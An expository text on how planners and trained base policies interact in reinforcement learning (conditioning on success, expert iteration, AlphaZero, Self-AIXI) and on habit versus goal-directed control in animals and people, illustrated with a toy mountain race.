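The planners described so far start every decision from the same base policy and discard their work afterwards. An agent can instead train its base policy to reproduce the planner's choices, then plan again from the improved policy. This saves computation and can also repair incoherence, the mismatch between the later choices a planner assumes and those the agent will make. In the mountain race, the conditioned runner took the ridge only 40% of the time because of this mismatch.

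### Measuring incoherence

Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence by comparing a policy with a reference policy based on its own future behaviour. For this purpose, let Qπ(s,a) be the logarithm of the probability of success after action a when π itself makes the later choices. The reference policy is

πβ(a|s) ∝ exp(Qπ(s,a)/β)

and the incoherence of π is its KL divergence from that reference, added up over the states that π visits:

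κβ(π) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ πβ(·|sₜ) ) ]

At β = 1, the reference gives each action a probability proportional to its chance of success. The conditioned runner always turns correctly on the ridge, so it now wins with probability 1 on the ridge and 3/4 on the other trail. The reference therefore gives the ridge a probability of 4/7, or 57%. The conditioned runner takes the ridge 40% of the time, so the incoherence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.571) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.429) = 0.059.

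Repeatedly replacing a policy with its reference removes all incoherence in at most as many rounds as there are decisions, because the decisions settle one at a time, from last to first, as in policy iteration. In the race, two rounds lead to the policy that takes the ridge 57% of the time and wins 89% of races, so a coherent policy is not always the best one.

### Conditioning repeatedly

Retraining goes further because each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. The runner races with the conditioned policy, trains on all of those races, won and lost, and then again conditions the resulting policy on winning. The runner needs the lost races because training only on wins would also teach the runner to expect good luck.

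After the first round, the runner always turns correctly on the ridge. Each later round multiplies the ridge's probability by 1 and the forest's by 3/4 before rescaling, so the odds of choosing the ridge grow by a factor of 4/3.

| Rounds of conditioning | Ridge at the start | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 47% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 54% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 97.5% |
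| 19 | 99% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the incoherence falls from 0.059 after the first round to 0.002 after the third. It then rises towards log(7/4) = 0.56, because the runner passes the coherent value of 57% on the way to 100%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that incoherence vanishes when β falls to zero as the number of rounds grows.

They also prove that no round lowers the probability of success. Let q(a) be the chance of success after action a under the current policy, and m the average of q(a) over that policy's choices. Conditioning changes the probability of each action from π(a) to π(a)q(a)/m, so the new average of q is

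Σₐ π(a) q(a)² / m ≥ m

The inequality holds because Σₐ π(a) q(a)² − m² is the variance of q, which can't be negative. Later choices improve in the same way, and working backwards from the last decision extends the result to the whole episode. If the original base policy gives every action a positive probability, the sequence converges to a policy with the highest possible chance of success.

Karwowski and Douglas state the result as an improvement in return, but their proof concerns the probability of success. The two can differ when rewards are graded and outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.55 and a gamble that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average of exp(reward) is 1.733 for the sure option and 1.859 for the gamble, so every round of retraining makes the agent more likely to gamble. An agent that starts by choosing each option half the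 time has an expected reward of 0.525, and retraining lowers it towards 0.5.

### Retraining and temperature

In a deterministic world, conditioning multiplies the probability of each trajectory τ by exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward, and then rescales. The conditioned policy produces exactly this distribution when it acts, so the next round multiplies by exp(R(τ)) again. After k rounds,

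πₖ(τ) ∝ p0(τ) exp(k R(τ))

Conditioning the original base policy once at a temperature of 1/k gives the same result. The race fits this description if we count a slow finish as a reward of log(3/4), as Karwowski and Douglas do. Three rounds then give the winning ridge route a weight of 1 and each forest route a weight of (3/4)³ = 0.42, so the probability of taking the ridge is 1/1.84, or 54%, as in the table. A runner could reach the same policy in one step by conditioning on winning three races in a row along the same route.

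A third method keeps the base policy fixed and changes the reward. The planner adds log πₖ(a|s) to the original reward and conditions the original base policy on the sum. This gives the same policy as another round of retraining, even when outcomes are random. A faster version adds the logarithm to the already altered reward instead, which doubles the effective reward at each step, so three steps multiply it by eight. This version works only in a deterministic world.

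Retraining also stops being equivalent to lowering the temperature when outcomes are random. In Karwowski and Douglas's example, one action leads to a weak position with probability 3/4 and a strong one with probability 1/4, and the other action leads to either with probability 1/2. The agent succeeds 1/3 of the time from the weak position and 2/3 of the time from the strong one. Two rounds of retraining square each action's average chance of success, which gives the first action a probability of 25/61, or 41.0%. Halving the temperature squares the chance of success at each position before averaging, which gives 7/17, or 41.2%.

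The difference can be much larger. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble on 1 or 0, lowering the temperature to a tenth made the agent gamble 98.7% of the time, while ten rounds of retraining make it gamble 77% of the time.

A low temperature requires more computation at every decision, for example to sample many candidates and keep the best, while retraining does this work once. But retraining also weakens whatever protection the original base policy provided. In a deterministic world, ten rounds with a KL penalty of β have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/10. Two rounds with a 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it was originally, compared with up to 10 times after one round.

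### Three training loops

Policy iteration is the simplest way to make each improved policy the next base policy. It uses the current policy's action values to revise every state in each round, and its second round finds the best route through the race, as shown earlier. Most problems have too many states for this. Expert iteration, a name that Karwowski and Douglas trace to Thomas Anthony and colleagues in 2017, trains a network on the states that the agent meets:

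1. Run the planner from the current base policy and record its choices.
2. Train the base policy to predict those choices.
3. Give the trained base policy to the planner and repeat.

In the race, this loop can get stuck where policy iteration does not. If the planner uses plain rollouts, the runner takes the forest and never reaches the ridge. The training data then contain no turns on the ridge, so the base policy's turns there are still decided by coin toss, and the next rollouts again give the ridge a value of 1/2. The runner wins 3/4 of races however long the loop runs. A runner who trains on conditioned choices does not get stuck, because 40% of races still go over the ridge.

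AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, uses tree search as the planner and plays against itself to produce the data:

1. Play games in which tree search chooses each move, using the network's move probabilities p and value estimate v.
2. For each position, store the search's visit shares π and the final result z.
3. Train the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a).
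4. Repeat with the new network.

Reducing the first term of the training objective improves the value estimates. The second term is the KL divergence of the network's probabilities from the visit shares, plus a constant, so reducing it moves the base policy towards the search's choices.

Tree search avoids the trap because it improves the ridge turn during the search. After 100 simulations, it had given the ridge 81% of the visits. If the network learns that share and the correct values of 1 and 3/4, the formula for visit shares gives the ridge about 94% in the second round and 98% in the third. Repeated conditioning needs 19 rounds to reach 99%.

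Whether the first round favours the optimal actions may also explain when reinforcement learning works in practice. Karwowski and Douglas cite experiments by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the best actions under a random policy are also the best under the optimal policy. The race doesn't meet this condition, because coin tosses favour the forest. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that deep reinforcement learning behaves much like conditioning on success, but they tested their theory only on toy problems and leave the exact connection open.

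### Iterative and amortised inference

Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, describe the two halves of these loops as two ways to compute the same posterior. Iterative inference optimises a distribution over actions separately for each situation. Amortised inference trains one function that maps any situation directly to a distribution, so the cost of training spreads over all later decisions. With q for the approximate posterior and H for its entropy, the objectives are

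Iterative: for each state, maximise over q: E_q[ log p(success|τ) ] + H(q)

Amortised: maximise over φ: the average over a dataset of { E_qφ[ log p(success|τ) ] + H(qφ) }

The first objective has a separate solution for each state, while the second has one set of parameters φ, usually network weights, for every state in the dataset. A runner who works out the route at every fork uses iterative inference, and one who has learned which way to turn at each kind of fork uses amortised inference. The second runner is faster but may turn the wrong way at a fork unlike those in training.

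Millidge and colleagues also separate methods that infer a sequence of actions from those that infer a policy. Most planning algorithms are iterative and produce action sequences, whereas learning without a world model usually produces amortised policies. The classification also shows similarities between some methods. For example, the cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) differ only in how they define the probability of success. The cross-entropy method keeps simulated action sequences whose reward exceeds a threshold, while MPPI weights the sequences by their exponentiated reward.

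In expert iteration, the planner performs iterative inference and training amortises its results. The next search then starts closer to the answer.

### When the planner and the policy drift apart

*Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a planner can depend on its base policy. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints had to reach a series of target poses, and a successful agent scored about 730. Planning with the exact simulator but random initial actions scored at most 11. A base policy trained on a successful agent's movements, but not given the target, scored 36 alone and 178 with the planner. But planning lowered the score when the same robot had to walk forwards. The same base policy scored 277 alone and at most 187 when the planner refined its actions with the exact simulator.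 The planner looked only 30 steps ahead and had no estimate of the value beyond that point.

The base policy can depend on the planner too. Byravan and colleagues found that policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on data from the planner didn't reliably work when the planner was switched off. Training the policy to imitate the planner's actions could help, but it can settle on bad behaviour if the planner can't improve on the base policy. The researchers combined imitation with updates that favour actions of high estimated value, and the resulting policy matched the planner's performance without planning. On new tasks, their method learned only slightly faster than a well-tuned learner without a world model.

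Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, study how drift harms the planner. Their planner uses MPPI in a learned world model. The base policy proposes some of the action sequences, and a network estimates the value beyond the point where each simulation stops. TD-MPC2, an earlier method, trains the base policy to choose actions with high estimated value, regardless of what the planner does. But the planner chooses the actions in the training data, so a base policy that drifts from the planner's choices reaches situations where the value estimates are based on little data. The planner then makes worse choices because it relies on those poor estimates.

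Another method, BMPC, prevents drift by training the base policy only to imitate the planner. Its training data include choices that the planner made with older networks, so the targets can conflict, and imitation can also fix on one way of acting too early. Serra-Gomez and colleagues combine the two aims in one objective:

J(π) = E[ Q(s,a) ] − λ KL(π‖πp)

Here π is the base policy and πp is a separate network that learns to approximate the planner's choices. The KL penalty usually takes the base policy as its reference, but in this objective the planner's distribution is the reference and training moves the base policy. At λ = 0, the policy objective matches that of TD-MPC2. As λ grows without limit, it approaches pure imitation of the planner, as in BMPC.

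They ran each method five times on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, and on HumanoidBench, a harder set in which a humanoid with hands has 61 actuators. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Method | Humanoid and dog tasks | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 886 | 255 |
| BMPC | 936 | 590 |
| Combined, λ = 0.1 | 940 | 532 |
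| Combined, λ = 1 | 939 | 723 |
| Combined, λ = 9 | 938 | 744 |

Differences on the easier set are small. On HumanoidBench, the combined method with λ = 1 or 9 did much better on average, but the 95% intervals are wide and overlap (261 to 868 for BMPC and 417 to 917 for λ = 1). The evidence is clearer on some tasks, such as stairs, where λ = 1 scored 326 against 81 for BMPC and the intervals don't overlap. On ordinary walking, the two were almost equal. These results support keeping the base policy near the planner and suggest that pure imitation is too strict for some hard tasks. The best λ varied between tasks, so users would have to tune it.

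Performance also depended on the direction of the KL divergence used to train πp. One direction makes the network settle on one of the planner's past ways of acting, and the other makes it spread over all of them. Spreading helped on the stairs, which required exploration, but hurt in a balancing task that required precision.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the extreme case of planning without a trained policy. It does not know which world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could describe. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) explains that AIXI gives more weight to simpler worlds, meaning those with lower Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes the world. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations.

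Let w(ν|h) be the weight of world ν after history h. The mixture of worlds predicts the next observation and reward e as

ξ(e|h,a) = Σν w(ν|h) ν(e|h,a)

AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected return in this mixture, assuming it will also choose optimally after every possible future observation. No computer could carry out this calculation, but it defines a standard for comparing other agents.

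Suppose a runner using a small version of AIXI doesn't know which ridge turn wins and gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. For a single race, the forest is better, with a 3/4 chance of winning compared with 1/2 for the ridge. Over three races, trying the ridge first wins 1/2 on average and reveals the correct turn, so the runner can expect 2.5 wins, compared with 2.25 from always taking the forest. AIXI therefore explores when the expected later gain from the information exceeds the immediate loss.

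Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture of worlds and adds a mixture of policies, which predicts its own actions:

ζ(a|h) = Σπ ω(π|h) π(a|h)

Each time the agent acts, Bayes' rule raises the weight ω of policies that predicted the action. Self-AIXI then chooses

a = argmaxₐ Qζ(h,a)

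where Qζ is the expected return in the mixture of worlds if ζ makes all the later choices. In the terms of the two-part model, ζ is the base policy, and the planner improves on it by one step. The improved action becomes evidence about the agent, so ζ gradually learns the improvement and the next step starts from there.

#### When Self-AIXI approaches AIXI

The convergence argument uses two gaps. Let Δ(h) be how far the value of following ζ falls short of the best value after history h, and let g(h) = maxₐ Qζ(h,a) − Vζ(h) be the gain from one improved action. The Bellman equation gives

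Δ(h) ≤ g(h) + γ maxₐ E[ Δ(next history) | a ]

As ζ learns to predict the agent's choices, it puts nearly all its probability on the improved action, so g shrinks to zero. To bound the second term, Catt and colleagues assume that the expected shortfall after any action is at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the actions the agent takes, where 1 + α < 1/γ. If g is below ε on average, the average shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ(1 + α)), so it shrinks to zero as g does.

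The theorem therefore requires that the true world be in the agent's class of worlds, that the agent's own policy be in its class of policies, and that the bound on shortfalls hold. Catt and colleagues call this last property being sensible off-policy, and they only conjecture that Self-AIXI has it, apart from exotic cases. The result holds on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces, so it doesn't guarantee good choices after histories the agent never meets.

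The race shows how the third condition can fail. Suppose ζ gives most of its weight to policies that take the forest but would toss a coin on the ridge. Self-AIXI then values the ridge at about 1/2 and takes the forest, as those policies do, whereas AIXI would take the ridge every time. Self-AIXI would turn correctly if it reached the ridge, but it never sees itself do so. Its true policy may therefore be in the class, but that policy gains no weight over rivals that differ only on the ridge. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves more generally that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable world and a version of the simplicity prior for which this kind of agent doesn't converge to the optimal planner.

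Occasional random actions can solve this problem. In the race, they would sometimes take the runner to the ridge, where the self-model could learn the correct turn. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add such exploration and prove that, even without the third condition, Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small margin of the best value. They prove a similar result for an agent that has no world model. This agent predicts its own future returns and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can stop exploring too soon.

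The second condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its self-model, which must contain that policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in two. These small tests suggest that self-prediction can be useful, but the approximations are too far from the ideal agents to test the theorem.

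### Where the two parts merge

Repeated training reaches a fixed point when the planner returns the base policy it received:

Plan(π, R, M) = π

The agent could then switch the planner off without changing its behaviour, since the base policy already contains every improvement the planner would make. Whether this fixed point is optimal depends on the planner. If the planner considers every action in every state, as in policy iteration, the fixed point satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is therefore optimal. The fixed points of conditioning and KL-penalised reweighting need not be optimal, because these methods can't introduce an action that the base policy never takes, so a runner who always takes the forest is already at one.

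Some trained policies perform almost as well alone as with their planners. In robot tasks, for example, Byravan and colleagues removed the planner without losing performance. But AlphaGo Zero's network is far weaker at Go without search, even after training, because a single pass through the network can't reproduce what the search finds in each new position.

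## Habit and planning in people and animals

If habit is the base policy of a person or an animal, practice changes it in some of the ways that retraining changes a program's base policy. Researchers can't switch off planning in a rat or a person the way they can switch off search in a Go program, so they set up situations in which a habit and a plan would lead to different actions.

### Outcome devaluation

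The standard test, outcome devaluation, has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets.

Withholding the pellets matters because a rat that received one after pressing could learn from that experience to stop. Without them, the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it already knows: pressing produces pellets, and it no longer wants them. If it presses less than rats whose food kept its value, psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed. If it presses just as much, the food's current value isn't controlling the action, and they call it a habit. A rat that keeps pressing may still know what the lever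 does and that it no longer wants the food, but fail to use that knowledge.

Drummond and Niv (2024) present the test as a way to decide between two older theories. Edward Tolman held that animals learn which outcome an action brings, so they should respond to a change in the outcome's value or in its link to the action. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a connection between a situation and an action, and that this connection contains no information about the outcome.

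Rats fit Tolman's theory early in training and Thorndike's later. Moderately trained rats press a lever less for devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). However, rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Entering the food tray, the final step, also stays sensitive, although the evidence for this is weaker.

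Brain lesions separate habitual from goal-directed control more directly. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task almost normally but stay goal-directed however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes rats act out of habit even after only moderate training.

### Two controllers

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain this pattern with two controllers that estimate the same action values in different ways. One, which they identify with the prefrontal cortex, searches ahead through a learned model of the task. The other, which they identify with the dorsolateral striatum, stores, or caches, a single number for each action in each situation. Researchers call the first kind of control model-based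 and the second model-free.

Suppose a runner in the mountain race has learned to take the ridge and the winning turn, and then hears that the fast finish no longer counts. The search controller immediately computes that the ridge is now worth 0 and the forest 3/4, but the cached value of the ridge is still 1. Even if each new experience completely replaces the old cached value, the runner loses two races before changing trails. The first loss lowers the value of the turn on the ridge, and that lower value reaches the choice at the start only in the second race.

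When the controllers disagree about an action's value, the agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance. This variance measures how uncertain the agent is about the value, not how much outcomes vary by chance.

Search makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation immediately affects the values of all earlier actions. But an animal can't explore every branch, so each step of search adds calculation error. Cached values need almost no calculation, but new information is slow to change the values of earlier actions. Experience never removes all uncertainty, because the animal allows for changes in the world and gradually discounts old observations.

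Some invented numbers show how these assumptions can produce the results in rats. Suppose that after long training, limited data contribute a variance of 0.004 to the search estimate and 0.012 to the cached one, and that halving the relevant data doubles these figures. Each step of search adds a further 0.006 to the variance of the search estimate. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and entering the tray is one.

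| Situation | Variance of search | Variance of cached value | Controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, a quarter of the data | 0.016 + 0.012 = 0.028 | 0.048 | Search |
| Lever, long training | 0.004 + 0.012 = 0.016 | 0.012 | Cached values |
| Food tray, long training | 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.010 | 0.012 | Search |
| Lever, long training shared between two actions | 0.008 + 0.012 = 0.020 | 0.024 | Search |

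The simulations in the 2005 paper, which tracked a probability distribution for each value, gave control to the same controller in each of these cases. The explanation depends on the assumed calculation error in search. Without that error, search would always be more certain and habits would never form. The researchers aimed to reproduce the qualitative pattern rather than the exact response rates.

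Both controllers optimise the same reward, and the cached one takes over when it is likely to be more accurate, so on this theory a habit isn't irrational. The theory differs from the two-part model because one controller's estimate replaces the other's instead of revising it. Daw, Niv and Dayan mention a closer match to that model, in which the brain searches part of the way and uses cached values beyond that point, much as game-playing programs do.

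### The two-step task

Devaluation gives a researcher one brief test per animal. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that tests for planning on every trial. A participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to situation X 70% of the time and to situation Y 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. In either situation, the participant then chooses between two more options, each with its own chance of a money reward. These chances drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

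Trials with a rare transition distinguish cached values from planning. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in Y, and wins. Cached values would favour choosing A again, because A came before a reward. A planner would favour B, because Y is now more attractive and B is more likely to lead there. If the value of Y rises by d, the planned value of B rises by 0.7d and that of A by only 0.3d. Cached values therefore predict that a reward makes people more likely to repeat their first choice after any transition, whereas planning predicts that a reward makes them less likely to repeat it after a rare transition.

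Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each, and the group showed both patterns. The effect of reward was clearly positive in 14 people, the reversal was clear in 10, and both were clear in 7. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes cached and planned values. The median weight was 61% on cached values and 39% on planned ones. People also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it had led to a reward.

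Brain scans suggest that the habit and planning controllers are not entirely separate. Activity in the ventral striatum tracks reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward. This signal reflected planned values as well as cached ones, although most researchers had attributed it to cached values alone. It reflected planned values more strongly in people who planned more.

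#### Misunderstood instructions

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare dispute the conclusion that people mix two systems. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* recounts that they came to the question by accident, when an experiment on habits showed some effects of reward that neither kind of control could explain. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) tested one version about magic carpets on 21 people and another about spaceships on 24. *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (2019) reports that people who received the fuller instructions planned their choices and showed little or no influence of cached values.

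A planner with a wrong model can look like a mixture of planning and habit. Suppose a participant believes that the transitions change over time, and that a rare one means A now usually leads to Y. After choosing A, landing in Y and winning, this participant will choose A again to return to Y. The choice is planned, but it is also what cached values predict. If the participant reasons this way on only some trials, the data will show both patterns. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare, in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), show that small changes to the design can make an agent with only cached values produce the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning.

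Later work supports part of this criticism. Castro Rodrigues (2022) tested people on a variant of the task before and after explaining its structure. Without the explanation, rewards directly reinforced the preceding actions, and only a minority of people learned to plan from experience. The explanation greatly increased planning. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task also gave people little incentive to plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report that people adjust how much they plan to the demands of the environment, so one person's planning weight may differ from task to task.

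But clear instructions don't remove every sign of automatic learning. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalyses data from a story version of the task whose instructions said explicitly that an option's position on the screen was irrelevant. People were still more likely to choose the same position again after a reward. Misunderstanding the transitions doesn't easily explain this. So there is good evidence that people plan in the two-step task, and they probably also learn some values automatically, but the 61% figure isn't a reliable measure of how much.

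### A default policy that makes replanning cheap

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose a theory much closer to the two-part model. It uses Todorov's linear equations, in which the planner pays for diverging from a default policy. Their interest is in what a brain could store to make planning fast. Instead of searching, it could keep a map of how states connect under the default policy and combine this map with whatever rewards currently apply:

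exp(v/β) = M P exp(r/β)

Here r lists the rewards at the possible goals, v lists the values of all the other states, and P gives the probabilities of stepping from each of those states directly to each goal. M, the default representation, measures how close those states are to one another under the default policy, including the effect of any negative rewards on the way. If the goals change, only r changes, and the brain can find the new values with one round of multiplication and addition.

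An earlier proposal, the successor representation, also stores a map of future states, but one based on the agent continuing to follow its current policy. In the mountain race, if a runner has long practised the winning route and the organisers then swap the results of the two ridge turns, the runner's successor representation predicts that the ridge leads to the old finish, now worth 0, so the runner takes the forest. A default representation based on coin tosses includes both turns. At β = 0.1, and with the forest counted as a certain 0.75, it still gives the ridge a probability of 86%, and on the ridge the runner takes the newly winning turn.

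People can often solve this kind of problem. In one experiment that Piray and Daw simulate, participants learned a three-stage task and then found a large new reward at an end point they had previously avoided. Many changed their first choice without having travelled from the start to the new reward. The theory also reproduces Tolman's finding that rats avoid the path to a box where they have received a shock, even on the first attempt. A new barrier requires a change to the map itself, but the brain can make a small correction without relearning the rest.

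On random decision trees seven levels deep, Piray and Daw's method found paths whose cost was close to the minimum. It does badly in some tasks with random outcomes, because it keeps Todorov's assumption that the agent controls the transitions between states. For example, when offered either a modest reward or a state where every action yields 10 or −10 with equal probability, their model chooses the gamble, as if the agent could make sure of getting the 10. Piray and Daw predicted that people would either make the same mistake or take longer to plan, but in 2021 they knew of no test of this.

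#### Where the default shows

The default can change with experience. In Piray and Daw's model, it moves a small step towards each transition the agent makes, so frequent choices gradually become the default. A strong habit at a late choice can then distort an earlier one. Suppose the runner's default takes the old turn on the ridge 99% of the time but still gives both options at the start equal probability. After the swap, at β = 0.1, the runner takes the ridge only 11% of the time, because overcoming the habit there carries a penalty equivalent to 0.46 in reward. When the runner does reach the ridge, the runner takes the new turn more than 99% of the time.

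In one simulation, an agent practised reaching a goal in one of four rooms. The default policy it learned helped when the goal moved within that room, but when the goal moved to another room, the agent tended to enter the original room first.

The same penalty could explain why some actions take effort. In the Stroop task, people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they often read the word instead. Suppose the default policy reads the word 90% of the time and names the ink 10% of the time, and that naming the ink correctly earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.25, the planner reads the word 14% of the time. Doubling the reward reduces this to 0.3%. These numbers are only illustrative, but people's errors also fall when researchers offer money for correct answers.

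A signal that predicts food can also affect behaviour without changing what any action does. If an animal learns that a signal precedes a certain food and, separately, that a lever produces the same food, it later presses the lever more when the signal appears. In the theory, the signal makes the food more probable under the default policy, and so favours the action that produces it. A planner with no reward to gain follows its default, so the effect should persist when the animal is full, as it does in rats.

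There is also some neural evidence from grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves about, which might encode the map M. Their firing pattern changed when experimenters put walls in an open box to make a hairpin maze, but not when rats learned to run the same hairpin route without walls. This fits a map that depends on the layout and a fixed default, and counts against one that follows the current policy. It is in some tension with the explanation of habit, because the default has to stay stable enough for the map and still absorb repeated behaviour. Piray and Daw answer that the default changes slowly.

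They also point out that the biases alone aren't evidence of planning, because an agent that learned its values without a model but was subject to the same penalty would show the same Stroop errors. Only the replanning results require the stored map to explain them.

### Compression and repetition

Two other accounts explain habits without cached values. One is policy compression, which applies the information-theoretic reading of the KL penalty to people. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* calls the mutual information between states and actions the complexity of a policy. A person who can afford only limited complexity does best to choose

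π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

where P(a), the base policy, is how often the person takes action a across all situations. It depends on the improved policy, so one has to solve for both together.

For example, suppose three pictures appear equally often. Two call for the left button and one for the right, and a correct press earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.72, the best compressed policy presses left 93% of the time for the first two pictures and 47% of the time for the third. It presses left 78% of the time overall, although left is correct only 67% of the time. If β is above about 1.44, the best policy is to press left whatever the picture.

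*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) found this bias towards frequent actions in people across a set of tasks. The bias was stronger when several situations called for the same action and when people had more to remember. A fixed uniform default wouldn't explain the first effect, because it favours no action over another.

The other account drops reward from habit altogether. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits grow through repetition alone. Each time an animal takes an action in some situation, the habit strength of that action moves a little towards 1 and the strengths of the alternatives move towards 0:

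H(a|s) ← H(a|s) + α [ 1(a taken) − H(a|s) ]

If the habit strengths add up to 1 at the start, they always do, so H is a policy. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, an action that starts at 50% reaches 82% after a hundred repetitions. Reward affects habit only indirectly, by leading the goal-directed system to repeat the action. Piray and Daw update their default policy with a similar rule, but their planner uses that policy to calculate values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig instead combine habit and planning as separate influences on choice.

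| Account | What a habit consists of | What produces it | How planning overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | A cached value for each action | Past reward | Search takes over when it is more certain |
| Linear reinforcement learning | A default probability for each transition | Past transitions | Reward outweighs the penalty for divergence |
| Policy compression | The overall frequency of each action | Limited capacity | Reward justifies a more complex policy |
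| Habits without values | A strength for each action in a situation | Repetition | The goal-directed system has more weight |

In the two-step task, people repeated choices regardless of reward. Models in which habits have no cached values predict this directly, and researchers have also explained it by policy compression. Models based on cached values need an extra term to account for it. In these data, at least, part of habit seems to be a tendency to act that doesn't depend on cached values, which is how the two-part model represents habit.

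### Overtraining in people

All of these accounts except compression predict that long practice will strengthen habits, but this has been surprisingly hard to show in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues were the first to show it, in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted more than those who had trained for one day.

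de Wit and colleagues reported five failures to find such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the wrists. Some had two training trials for each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participants. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference. A second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 trials per signal, and the group with the most training was no less flexible than the group with four. A third used rewards and compared 32 repetitions with 160. The last two repeated Tricomi's procedure and didn't reproduce the result.

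These failures are weaker evidence against habits than they might seem. The shock experiment gave only weak statistical evidence against an effect, and 96 trials are few compared with the practice behind everyday habits. People are also told explicitly what has changed, which makes planning easy. But the results do undermine the common inference that someone who keeps responding for a devalued outcome must have strong habits. In a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, the cause may be weak planning instead.

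Other researchers have offered more specific replies, which partly conflict. One is that people form habits so quickly that even the short training brings them to full strength. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues instead that participants who seemed to act from habit still valued the outcome, because the devaluation hadn't worked properly. Its experiment replaced food with money to fix this and again found no effect of training length. Changing the test may not help either, since Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward also fails to detect habits.

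Two other approaches have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in daily life. Longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation, but more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they practised more. An exploratory analysis also linked learning from cached values to goal-directed behaviour rather than habit, which is hard to reconcile with the two-controller theory.

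*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* comes closer to separating a practised default from the process that revises it. Participants learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Those who had overtrained on one set were more biased towards it when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, but the bias had largely disappeared at 2.5 to 3 seconds. This suggests that the habit was present all along and people could override it given enough time. If leaving the default carried a fixed penalty, the bias would be the same at both speeds. A search whose penalty shrinks with each simulation, as in AlphaGo Zero, fits the result better.

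### How far ahead people look

Devaluation and the two-step task can reveal whether someone plans, but they require only one or two steps of foresight. Board games allow longer plans. One useful game is a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. Its rules are simple, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that it has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

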